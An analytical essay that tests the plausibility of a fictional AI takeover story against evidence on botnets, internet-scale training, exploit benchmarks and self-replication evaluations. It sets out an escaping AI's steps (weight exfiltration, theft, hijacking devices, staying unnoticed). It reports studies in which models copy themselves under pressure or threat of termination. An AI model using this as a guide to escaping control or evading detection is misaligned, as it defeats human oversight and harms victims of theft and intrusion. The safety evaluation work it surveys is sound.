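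The clearest case of hoarding is EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the US National Security Agency kept secret for years. Millions of machines were open to the attack during that time, and no rival used it to take them over. After it leaked in 2017, the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, although Microsoft had issued a fix two months before. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. A buyer who paid that much to spy on a few people would have good reason not to use it on a billion phones, since somebody would notice and Google would fix the flaw.

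The critic's argument is stronger for cheap devices, where criminals do compete. Mirai removed rival software from the devices it infected and closed the routes others might use to get in. But an existing infection can also help a newcomer. Krebs describes how Kimwolf used a weakness in residential proxy services to get inside home networks, where it infected millions of Android TV boxes "virtually overnight". Earlier intruders had already opened a way past the routers, so Kimwolf's operators did not have to find untouched homes. XCPE's manufacturer sold several criminal groups access to the same boxes.

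Sharing a device works less well for Clippy. Several proxy services can use one internet connection without much trouble, but two programs that both need the whole processor slow each other down. Clippy would have to remove competing programs, as Mirai did.

If all the networks in the table had been active at once, with no device in more than one, they would have had fewer than 100 million machines, which doesn't support the idea that rivals have taken everything. The remaining devices may be free because they are well protected or because criminals have no use for them. The second reason seems to be at least part of the explanation. Sality's operator made at least $150,000 in eight years by redirecting cryptocurrency payments, which is little reason to infect another hundred million computers and attract the police. An AI that wanted computing power for itself would have a use for machines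 that criminals ignore.

The critic is right that one new flaw rarely gives an attacker access to every machine. Defenders can also search for flaws with AI, as Hornby did for Zcash, and Clippy can't use the ones they fix. A flaw that nobody else knew about could still give a newcomer more machines than any criminal has ever held. To reach a billion devices, the flaw would have to affect a system as common as Android, work remotely without any action by the owner, and remain unpatched on about a third of the devices.

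## Running one model on scattered machines: the engineering evidence

A billion hijacked devices would be useless to Clippy if its 50-terabyte model could not run on them. An anonymous critic on LessWrong expected Clippy to lose at least 99.999% of its speed once it left its original hardware, while Gwern expected it to keep about a fifth. Groups that have since trained language models over the internet kept well over a fifth of their speed, but they used powerful machines and models hundreds of times smaller than Clippy, and nobody has done anything similar with phones.

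### Copying 50 terabytes

Copying 50 terabytes takes about 11 hours at 10 gigabits a second, which is fast for one cloud server. If Clippy started at three in the morning, it would finish at two in the afternoon. In the story the researcher is still asleep when the transfer ends, so the connection is probably several times faster. At 40 gigabits a second the copy takes under three hours. Home computers would be far too slow to pass on further copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical consumer upload speed, and at that rate the copy takes 77 days.

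Real models are much smaller. DeepSeek v3, whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about a 75th of Clippy's size. They would cross the same 10-gigabit connection in nine minutes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and would take 13 minutes.

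Gwern puts copies of the model on ordinary smartphones, shrunk to 1% of the original size. Each copy still takes up 500 gigabytes, nearly as much as DeepSeek v3. Some expensive phones can store that much, but a model must fit in working memory to run at a useful speed, and good phones in 2025 had 8 to 16 gigabytes. A phone that read the whole model from storage at 4 gigabytes a second would take about two minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Phones in 20XX may have enough memory, since 16 gigabytes has to double only five times to exceed 500.

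Sending out the compressed copies is also slow. A phone that downloads 100 megabits a second would take 11 hours to download 500 gigabytes. A billion devices doing this at once would need 100,000 terabits a second, more than 3,000 times the traffic in the record attack by the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. Most nodes avoid this problem because they receive only small specialised models, but the full Clippy must still run somewhere.

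### Why one model is hard to split

A neural network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. When no machine can hold the whole stack, each can hold some consecutive layers and send its activations to the machine holding the next ones. Clippy begins to do this on Friday, as soon as it has broken into enough computers.

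To hold 50 terabytes in graphics memory, Clippy would need about 2,100 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. If it linked them in a chain over the internet, the activations would have to pass through every card to produce each token. If each card took 24 milliseconds to read through its weights and another 20 to send the result to the next card, a token would take about a minute and a half. A data centre's connections are fast enough for many chips to work on the same layer at once, so a data centre might produce the token in a tenth of a second, roughly a thousand times faster.

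The chain gets much more done if Clippy works on many texts at once. While the last card finishes a token for one text, the others can work on different texts, just as a car factory has many cars on the line at once. A long delay slows any single line of reasoning but has far less effect on the total amount of work done.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries each second, also limits the total. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times less than bandwidth inside a data centre. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet. They calculate that without compression, a slice of the model would have had to send 671 megabits of activations for each piece of text, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second. The typical contributor's card needed only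 0.28 seconds for its calculations, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

Training adds another kind of traffic, because many copies of a model normally process different data and must then combine their results into one update to the weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips exchange these updates several times a second. Epoch AI estimated how long training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take if home computers did this in the most straightforward way. Exchanging one update at 60 megabits a second would take eight days, so the roughly 235,000 updates needed would take around 5,000 years.

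Other work needs almost no communication between machines. A controller can send each machine one piece of source code to check for flaws and receive a short report at the end. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, divides its work into separate jobs like this. Epoch AI puts its peak speed, in 2020, at 2.43 billion billion operations a second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. According to Epoch AI, 100 days at this speed would provide enough operations to train a model of GPT-4's generation. However, volunteers' computers could not have exchanged data fast enough to train such a model in the usual way.

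Clippy's search for software flaws on Sunday is therefore the most believable use of its scattered machines. But each machine, or well-connected group of machines, has to be able to hold a model good enough to find the flaws. A thousand phones running small models may all miss a flaw that one full copy of Clippy would find.

### The dispute over five orders of magnitude

The critic, the same cryptographer who objected to the story's floating-point numbers, had also written software for supercomputers. He called it absurd that Clippy could come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance on scattered cloud machines. He based the figure partly on delay. A message can cross a supercomputer's internal network in under 100 nanoseconds but takes tens of milliseconds to travel between clouds, at least 100,000 times as long. He also argued that a chip designed for one task can be about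 100,000 times faster than a more general one, as happened when Bitcoin miners stopped using graphics cards. He admitted that neural networks were outside his field.

Gwern answered convincingly on hardware that graphics processors and Google's AI chips are already specialised for neural networks, and that nobody would train anything on an ordinary Nvidia card if some other chip were 10,000 times faster. The real difference is far smaller. Nvidia's H100 data-centre processor is rated at about six times the speed of its RTX 4090 gaming card for this kind of calculation.

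Gwern replied to the objection about delay that most of Clippy's work consists of separate trial runs, which machines can do in parallel. He pointed to Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained by running self-play games on their computers. He argued that if working over the internet had made the project 10,000 times slower, it would not yet have completed even a few days' worth of training. He also cited volunteer training of ALBERT, a small language model, and put the overhead of crowdsourcing at about fivefold.

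Both examples are real, but they are weak evidence about a 50-terabyte model. Leela Zero's network fits on one volunteer's graphics card, and each game is independent of the others. The large version of ALBERT has about 18 million parameters, taking up less than a tenth of a gigabyte. The story links to *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, a 2021 paper that tested such training and described how 40 volunteers trained a Bengali language model together. Gwern also mentions software that uses nearly half of the theoretical speed of computer clusters, but those clusters had fast internal connections, which Clippy lacks.

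*SWARM Parallelism*, another of the linked papers, supports Gwern better on large models. Epoch AI explains that under the paper's "square-cube law", doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations each slice has to send but quadruples the calculations it has to do. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time on communication as the model grows. This favours Clippy as long as each machine can hold a reasonable slice. A phone can't, and splitting Clippy into more pieces means more hand-overs between machines.

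Gwern's last defence was that Clippy could seize a supercomputer for any work that couldn't be divided among scattered machines. The private supercomputer that Clippæ enter on Tuesday could hold ten copies of the original Clippy, and its designer packed its parts tightly so that data wouldn't have to travel far. Clippæ would have much less reason to want it if scattered nodes worked just as well.

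### What internet runs have achieved

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by large cloud companies, which link their own distant data centres, from training by communities that pool computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a corporate example, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A company can lay fast private cables between such sites. Clippæ have to use their nodes' existing connections, so the community runs are the better test of the story's scenario.

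The most relevant example is Pluralis-8B, a model that Avraham and colleagues trained for 40 days in May and June 2026. They work for Pluralis Research, which promotes this kind of training. Over the whole run, 330 outside machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and about 60 were active at a time. Each held one of the middle slices of the model. The company ran the first and last slices itself and kept some of its own machines on every middle slice, 44 in all.

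To fit the traffic through home connections, the engineers designed the model so that its slices could send their activations using a hundredth of the usual data. Machines that held the same slice trained independently instead of synchronizing every update, and every 20 steps they averaged a random 5% of their weights in the background. Outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Many left at once around step 40,000, and training recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

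The run processed 63% as much text per unit of rated computing speed as a data centre full of H100s would. This figure already allows for slower cards, so the 37% loss comes from distance, uneven hardware and machines constantly joining and leaving. That loss is far smaller than the fivefold loss Gwern expected, let alone the critic's 100,000-fold. The model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in a data centre, but both used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the compression itself reduced quality.

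Few hijacked devices would have qualified for this experiment. A contributor needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Half of the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests that many were servers or rented machines. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some machines were up to ten times faster than others. The machines in a botnet of gaming computers and phones would vary much more. By the end of the run, the outside machines had a total of 3.1 terabytes of graphics memory, enough to hold 6% of Clippy.

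In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on fewer and more powerful machines. At most 20 contributors took part in each round. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, among the most powerful AI processors available, and held a complete copy of the model. The copies trained separately for 20 minutes, then the contributors spent 70 seconds exchanging updates that the software had compressed more than 146-fold. The processors were therefore busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect.

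| Run | Size of weights at two bytes a parameter | Machines at one time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 20 GB | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s between them | Busy 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 144 GB | Up to 20 contributors with at least eight B200s each | Busy 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 17 GB | About 60 outside machines and 44 of the company's own | 63% of a data centre's output for the same rated speed |
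| Clippæ | 50,000 GB for the original model | 1 billion devices | No loss in Gwern's final sum |

Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest collaborative one of its kind. The blockchain company 0G Labs disputes this, and MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) repeats the company's claim to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. Even if the claim is true, that model would take up 214 gigabytes, less than half the size of the compressed Clippæ that Gwern puts on phones.

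Training can be inefficient even when every processor is busy. Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss recurred with every eightfold increase, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same result.

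Scattered machines have also done work that looks more like Clippæ's practice in simulated environments. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Most of them generated attempts at problems, a program scored the attempts, and a smaller group of machines used the scores to adjust the weights. The attempts could come from a version of the model a few steps out of date, so the machines generating them didn't have to wait for the latest weights. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself, so most of the work was easy to split among machines. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

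Volunteers have also split trained models between their computers to run them. According to the website of BigScience's *Petals* project, a 70-billion-parameter model run this way produces up to six tokens a second, and a 180-billion-parameter model up to four, which is fast enough for a conversation. These speeds also show that the critic's comparison of network delays greatly overstates the slowdown when a model needs to pass data between computers only a few times.

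All of these runs are tiny next to the largest ones in data centres. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4, a leading model of that year. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. The largest active network was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The computing used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest data-centre runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

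Epoch AI doubts they will hold. It thinks training at the largest scale over the internet is technically feasible, but nobody is likely to gather enough computers for it this decade. This makes Gwern's plot more plausible, because Clippæ do not have to recruit volunteers or pay them. Stealing a billion suitable machines would overcome what Epoch AI considers the main obstacle.

### Training Clippy2 in two days

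The botnet's most demanding task in the story comes between Tuesday and Thursday, when most of the nodes train Clippy2 from scratch. Gwern makes Clippy2 three orders of magnitude larger than Clippy. If he means the weights, they would take up 50,000 terabytes, and one copy would fill the memory of about 2.1 million gaming cards.

If each hand-over took 20 milliseconds, activations would need almost 12 hours to pass through a chain of 2.1 million cards. A training step also sends corrections back through the chain, which would take another 12 hours. Clippæ would therefore have time for only two steps, whereas Pluralis-8B took 60,000. Clippæ could process more text in each step, but that would not make the steps any faster.

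Clippæ could shorten the chain by splitting each layer across many cards working in parallel. In an ordinary model this requires so much communication that data centres usually keep it within one server, and Avraham and colleagues left it out of their system. Some researchers instead divide a model into "experts", so that each piece of text needs only a few of them. Gwern's suggestions include synthetic gradients, in which a small network predicts a layer's correction so that the layer does not have to wait for it. None of the internet runs described here used that method.

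Gwern gives Clippæ a new training method that cuts decades of work to days, so the story does not depend on existing techniques here. But faster learning would not by itself shorten the delay between machines. The finished model is also hard to fit in memory. By the end of the week there are 1,000 Clippy2s, which together need 50 gigabytes on each of the billion nodes, more than nearly all gaming cards can hold.

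### Checking the 100,000-fold claim

Gwern's closing calculation gives the botnet about 107,000 times HQU's computing, or 76,000 times if the count starts on Sunday, when Clippy captured the nodes. Gwern writes earlier that exchanging updates takes several hours for each batch, but the calculation leaves out this communication, and whether the botnet is worth having depends on how much computing is lost to it.

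| Loss from scattering the work | Botnet's computing over five days, compared with HQU's run |
|---|---|
| None | 76,000 times |
| 37%, as in Pluralis-8B | 48,000 times |
| Fivefold, as Gwern expected for small models | 15,000 times |
| Fiftyfold, if the loss from averaging copies keeps growing | 1,500 times |
| 100,000-fold, as the critic expected | 0.8 times |

If the critic were right, a billion hijacked devices would achieve less in five days than HQU did in one. The fiftyfold figure is only a rough guess, because it extends Epoch AI's calculation from 10,000 copies to half a billion, far beyond anything anyone has measured. Even so, it leaves Clippæ with a very large gain.

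For search, the exact loss matters less. Gwern's rule is that ten times the computing adds 200 Elo points, so a fivefold loss removes about 140 points, while a full 100,000-fold increase adds 1,000.

The weaker part of the calculation is the assumption that one of HQU's chips equals eight ordinary devices. This is reasonable for gaming computers, since Google's TPU v4, its main AI chip when Gwern wrote the story, was perhaps two to four times as fast as the best gaming card. But most of the billion devices would have to be phones, and matching a TPU v4 would have taken roughly a hundred good ones. If each phone were also available for only eight hours a day, while it charged and its owner slept, the figures in the table would fall by a factor of nearly 40. The botnet would then provide about 1,300 times HQU's computing power at Pluralis-8B's efficiency, or about 40 times with the fiftyfold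 loss.

Gwern also compares Clippæ with LevAIthan, the national laboratory's model, whose training used about 100 times as much computing as HQU's. He concludes that Clippæ have used 1,000 times as much as the largest earlier run and account for 90% of all the computing ever spent on such runs. That percentage is too low for his own numbers. If a record run happens every 18 months and each is twice the size of the last, LevAIthan and all its predecessors together used about twice as much computing as LevAIthan alone, which would make Clippæ's share 99.8%. With phones and communication losses included, the botnet's computing is between 0.4 and 13 times that used to train LevAIthan.

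## Controlled tests of AI agents at the same steps

People planned and carried out nearly all the thefts, frauds and break-ins described so far, whereas Clippy works alone. Since 2025 researchers have tested AI agents on several of the same tasks. An agent is a model that can run programs and act on the results without waiting for a person. In these tests agents have taken simulated money from copies of real contracts, installed models on computers they had just broken into, and turned known flaws in the Linux kernel into working attacks. But the researchers picked the targets, left out most defences and usually told the agents what to do.

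### Taking money from smart contracts

Smart contracts suit this kind of test because their code and balances are public. A researcher can copy a blockchain as it stood on a certain day, let an agent attack the copy and count how much it takes, without anyone losing money. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published such a test, called SCONE-bench. It came from a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, and contains 405 contracts that thieves attacked between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write a program that profited from it, and the researchers counted the best of eight attempts.

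Ten models together stole $550.1 million from 207 of the contracts, about as much as Clippy took in each of its thefts. All but a few million dollars came from thefts that the models could have read about in training. For a fairer count, the researchers looked at 34 thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these and took at most $4.6 million, which Clippy would spend on servers in five and a half minutes. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money. Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding on 13 of the 20 latest thefts. It took $3.5 million from one flawed token, compared with GPT-5's $1.12 million, because it went on to drain every pool that traded the token.

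The researchers then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, so a thief would have made a $218 profit.

One of these small attacks follows the same plan as Clippy's first theft. The flaw let anyone credit themselves with extra tokens. The agent created as many as it could profitably sell, then sold them on decentralised exchanges for about $2,500. In June, when the exchanges' pools held more money, the same attack could have brought in nearly $19,000. A thief independently found the other flaw four days after the agent did and used it to take about $1,000.

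SCONE-bench is easier than Clippy's task in several ways. Each agent starts with a million units of the network's own currency, while Clippy has no money on Friday. A million ether was worth about $2.7 billion at the time of the Bybit theft. Real thieves can borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction, so the starting money is a smaller advantage than it looks. In the simulation, nobody halts the network and the agent doesn't have to launder what it steals. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing keys, so their results don't apply to Clippæ's robbery of the game company.

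Other teams have reached very different results. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test with 117 flaws, most of them from competitions where programmers look for errors in contracts. On the part where agents must steal the funds, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, while GPT-5, about six months older, scored 33.3%. The agents worked on a clean private blockchain rather than a copy of a real one. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, objected that at least four of the flaws labelled highly severe cannot be exploited in practice.

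*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) ran a stricter test, using 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, when every model tested was already complete. Five agents each had six hours per theft, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. In a separate round, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases, so finding a flaw was often easier than exploiting it. Some agents gave up after failed transactions, and others could not combine the many steps of an attack. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security firm with an interest in showing that customers still need human auditors, and Peng was an intern there.

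Opus 4.5 had 13 successes in 20 on SCONE-bench, while the agents that Peng and colleagues tested had none in 110. Different test conditions probably explain the gap. Agents in SCONE-bench started with a large balance and had eight attempts, while those in the other test had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Weaker models can't explain the gap, since Peng and colleagues tested models newer than Opus 4.5.

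Results also depend on the hints agents get. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told agents which function of a contract was flawed and what type of flaw it had. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took on average 43.7% of what the original thief had taken. It took $57.4 million in total over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, though many of the thefts were old enough for the model to have read about them. When the agents had to find the flawed function themselves, the best one succeeded about half the time. *EvoPoC* describes a system built specially for such attacks, which succeeded on more than 78% of one set of contracts with every model tried.

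 *EvoPoC* (2026) puts the simulated takings on that set at more than $86 million for each model.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score. It rebuilt SCONE-bench around 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at building attacks, exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in total, $15 million more than the next best model. The amount taken by Anthropic's models on this test has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That trend has little room to continue, because a model that already exploits every contract can improve only by taking more from each.

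How much an agent can steal depends only partly on its skill. Xiao and colleagues found that more complex attacks did not bring in more money, and that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much the contract held. In the thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, the median profit was $49,000 and the largest was $513 million. Clippy needs one of the larger targets, and OpenAI points out that the most widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in its test. Zcash had that scrutiny for years, so Hornby's discovery with Opus 4.8 is better evidence that Clippy's first theft is plausible than any of these scores, although he chose where to look. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) reports that real attacks aided by language models are beginning to appear.

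### Getting servers and making copies

Once it has money, Clippy passes identity checks and rents servers. RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes simplified versions of both tasks. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto a machine and keeping it there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

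AISI thinks that agents are still unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score on the tests would not prove that a model could replicate. The fraud cases also suggest that buying one server is easier than what Clippy does. One server takes a working card, but Ho and Parks had to talk companies into raising their limits, and Clippy has to do that thousands of times in a weekend.

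In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several steps together for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities of AI. Their test closely resembles Clippy's first night. An agent has to get into a server through a flaw in its website, copy a model onto it and start the model running. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

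The tests included several Qwen models, which copied themselves. Alibaba lets anyone download those models' weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not release theirs, so the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | What it copied | Runs in which it took control of the server | Runs that left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
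| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was only 7%. The figure that leaves out refusals is the right one to compare with Clippy, since Clippy has no objection to breaking into computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, and GPT-5 succeeded in none.

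Opus 4 took control of the server every time but then nearly always failed to copy the weights or start the model, the same weakness that AISI saw in 2025 models. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did both. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without being told to, instead of copying them from the first machine. Clippy could not have done this because nobody had published its weights.

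Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single set of instructions, which each copy passed on to the next. The model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India without human intervention, using a different flaw each time. The third copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers stopped the experiment. At the 33% success rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so the result shows that such a chain is possible, but not how reliable it is.

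In a separate test of later steps in the chain, copies of Qwen3.5-122B replicated to a second server in 10 of 114 attempts. At that rate, a copy would have to attack about 11 servers to produce one successor. Each success took 30 to 60 minutes. Even if every copy produced another each hour, reaching a billion copies would take about 30 hours. Clippy's worm takes only 15 minutes, but it spreads a small program rather than the model itself.

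Air and colleagues list several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Each website had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or software that detects intruders. The login details for the server were stored in the website's own software, where real sites rarely keep them. The agent was also given the target's address. In a real attack it would have to find a vulnerable server with enough graphics memory, which they think is probably the main obstacle.

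That obstacle would be far greater for Clippy. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two powerful GPUs. Clippy takes up 50 terabytes, about 420 times as much, and very few websites run on a machine that could store it.

### Whether anyone told the agents to replicate

Air and colleagues told their agents to break in and make copies, and RepliBench also gives its agents specific tasks. Both therefore measure whether a model can replicate, not whether it would choose to, as HQU does in the story. By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

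Some researchers have tested what makes a model copy itself without being told to. According to Air and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a group of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory by Liu, Yu and colleagues, added a scenario in which the model is repeatedly threatened with termination. Experiments like these can show that pressure is enough to make a model copy itself without an order. They are weaker evidence that a model would start copying itself in an ordinary training run, because the researchers design the pressure and give the model the means to copy itself.

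The argument for testing replication draws heavily on work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In 2024 it described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Air and colleagues explain that such agents would be hard to stop because defenders couldn't contain them at any single point and would have to disable every copy.

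AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release. In 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that require one of its stricter levels of protection. These decisions do not refute METR's argument, and test results since then have made the ability look more likely.

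The better objection, which Air and colleagues accept, is the practical one that a leading model would first have to get its own weights out of the company and then find specialised hardware to run on. They reply that smaller models, which anyone can already download, are improving quickly. That reply is convincing for a criminal who sets an AI loose on purpose, but less convincing for Gwern's plot, in which the newest and largest model escapes by itself.

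### Breaking into computers

The break-ins in Palisade's test were short, but an attack on a company's network can take dozens of actions in the right order. In 2025 AISI tested models on a small network that imitated a real target. It divided the attack into nine stages and published results for the first three. Models increasingly passed the easiest of the three but seldom passed the other two, even though AISI tested each stage separately. Liu and colleagues saw a similar limit in models available up to January 2026. The models solved easy and medium security puzzles quickly, failed those that needed long plans, and rarely recovered from an error.

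Models have since improved sharply at one part of the job, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Clippy does this when it reads the bug report about damaged log files. ExploitGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions, sets a similar task. The agent receives a description of a flaw and proof that it exists, and has two hours to use the flaw to run its own code where it isn't allowed to. The 898 flaws, all since repaired, come from the Linux kernel, V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages) and many other projects.

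Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), compared with 15 cases for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview got in by another route in 69 more cases. It was also one of only two models that often succeeded against the Linux kernel. These results make Clippy's speed on Sunday believable for a model that starts with a clear report. Kellermann, however, could write such a report about Dirty Pipe only after months of complaints and much detective work.

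The testers had switched off some of the security features that make these attacks harder. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, left on an important barrier that confines an attack on V8 to a small area of memory. Mythos Preview got past it and took full control of V8 with 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions. The only other entry on the scoreboard to succeed did so with 2 of the 41 flaws and relied on a company's private tools. Anthropic ran its own models for both tests, but the ExploitBench researchers checked the results.

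Known flaws are less useful to Clippy than new ones, because owners may have patched them. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic had earlier set Mythos Preview to search for new flaws and build attacks on them, and that the model's success was a main reason for limiting access to it. In May 2026 they expected models of similar strength to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Defenders will have these models too, and Anthropic gives some defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Turning an attack that works on one test machine into a worm that can reach a billion phones would still take much more work.

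### From separate steps to a whole chain

The longest chain in these tests, Palisade's, repeats one kind of break-in against undefended servers. Clippy has to complete six different steps: the escape to the website's server, the counterfeiting, the server rentals, the worm, the second theft and the break-in at the private supercomputer. An agent with only one attempt and a 60% chance at each step, roughly the best score on RepliBench, would complete all six about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

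An agent can often try again, however, as long as nobody has noticed the failure. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt alerts somebody who stops the agent for good. After a failure that nobody notices, the agent is back where it started. Its chance of completing the step before anyone stops it is therefore

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*).

If *s* is 60% and defenders notice one failure in ten, the agent completes a step 94% of the time and all six steps 68% of the time. If they notice half the failures, these figures fall to 75% and 18%. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, so it overstates the chances of an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

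The tests measure only *s*, and only on easy targets. They don't estimate *d*, because a failed attack on a simulated blockchain or an unwatched server alerts nobody. *d* must also differ greatly from step to step. Clippy can try thousands of contracts before it finds one to rob, and few of their owners would notice the failures. But the plot could end on the first night if someone at MoogleBook noticed the weights being copied out.

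## How soon real intrusions were noticed, including those by AI agents

Records of real break-ins give some idea of how soon defenders notice an intruder, which the tests of AI agents could not show. The security companies that investigate break-ins report the dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery. In 2025 the median was three days in one large set of cases and two weeks in another. Most of Clippy's steps take less time than that, but few real intruders do anything as conspicuous as infecting a billion devices.

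### Seven things that nobody may notice

The plot of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* depends on seven things going unnoticed for a time.

| What must go unnoticed | Time the plot needs | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|
| The copying of the weights | About 1 day, until there are copies on other machines | MoogleBook's alarms stay silent |
| Clippy's presence on the first host | About 6 hours, until it starts to spread | The owner doesn't notice |
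| The flaw in the currency | About 1 day, until Clippy has cashed out | Traders and developers work it out on Saturday, too late |
| The false customers behind the cloud accounts | About 2 days, until Clippy has its botnet | No provider becomes suspicious |
| The implant (hidden software) on the billion nodes | About 6 hours, until the worm has spread and settled in | Researchers are studying the worm by Monday |
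| The second theft | About 12 hours, until the money is spent | Nobody notices for a week |
| The link between all of these | About 5 days, from Friday to Wednesday | Analysts make the connection on Wednesday, too late |

The times are rough estimates from the plot. The second theft needs much less time than Gwern gives it, because the money lasts only ten hours.

Some discoveries would hurt Clippy far more than others. MoogleBook could end the plot if it noticed the intrusion on the first night, while a cloud provider that detected a fake customer on Sunday would close only one account among thousands.

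### How long intruders stay hidden

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers break-ins the company investigated in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Spies stayed hidden much longer, for a median of 122 days, and so did North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at foreign companies under false names. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders secret access to equipment that can't run ordinary security software, averaged 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so after 393 days they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

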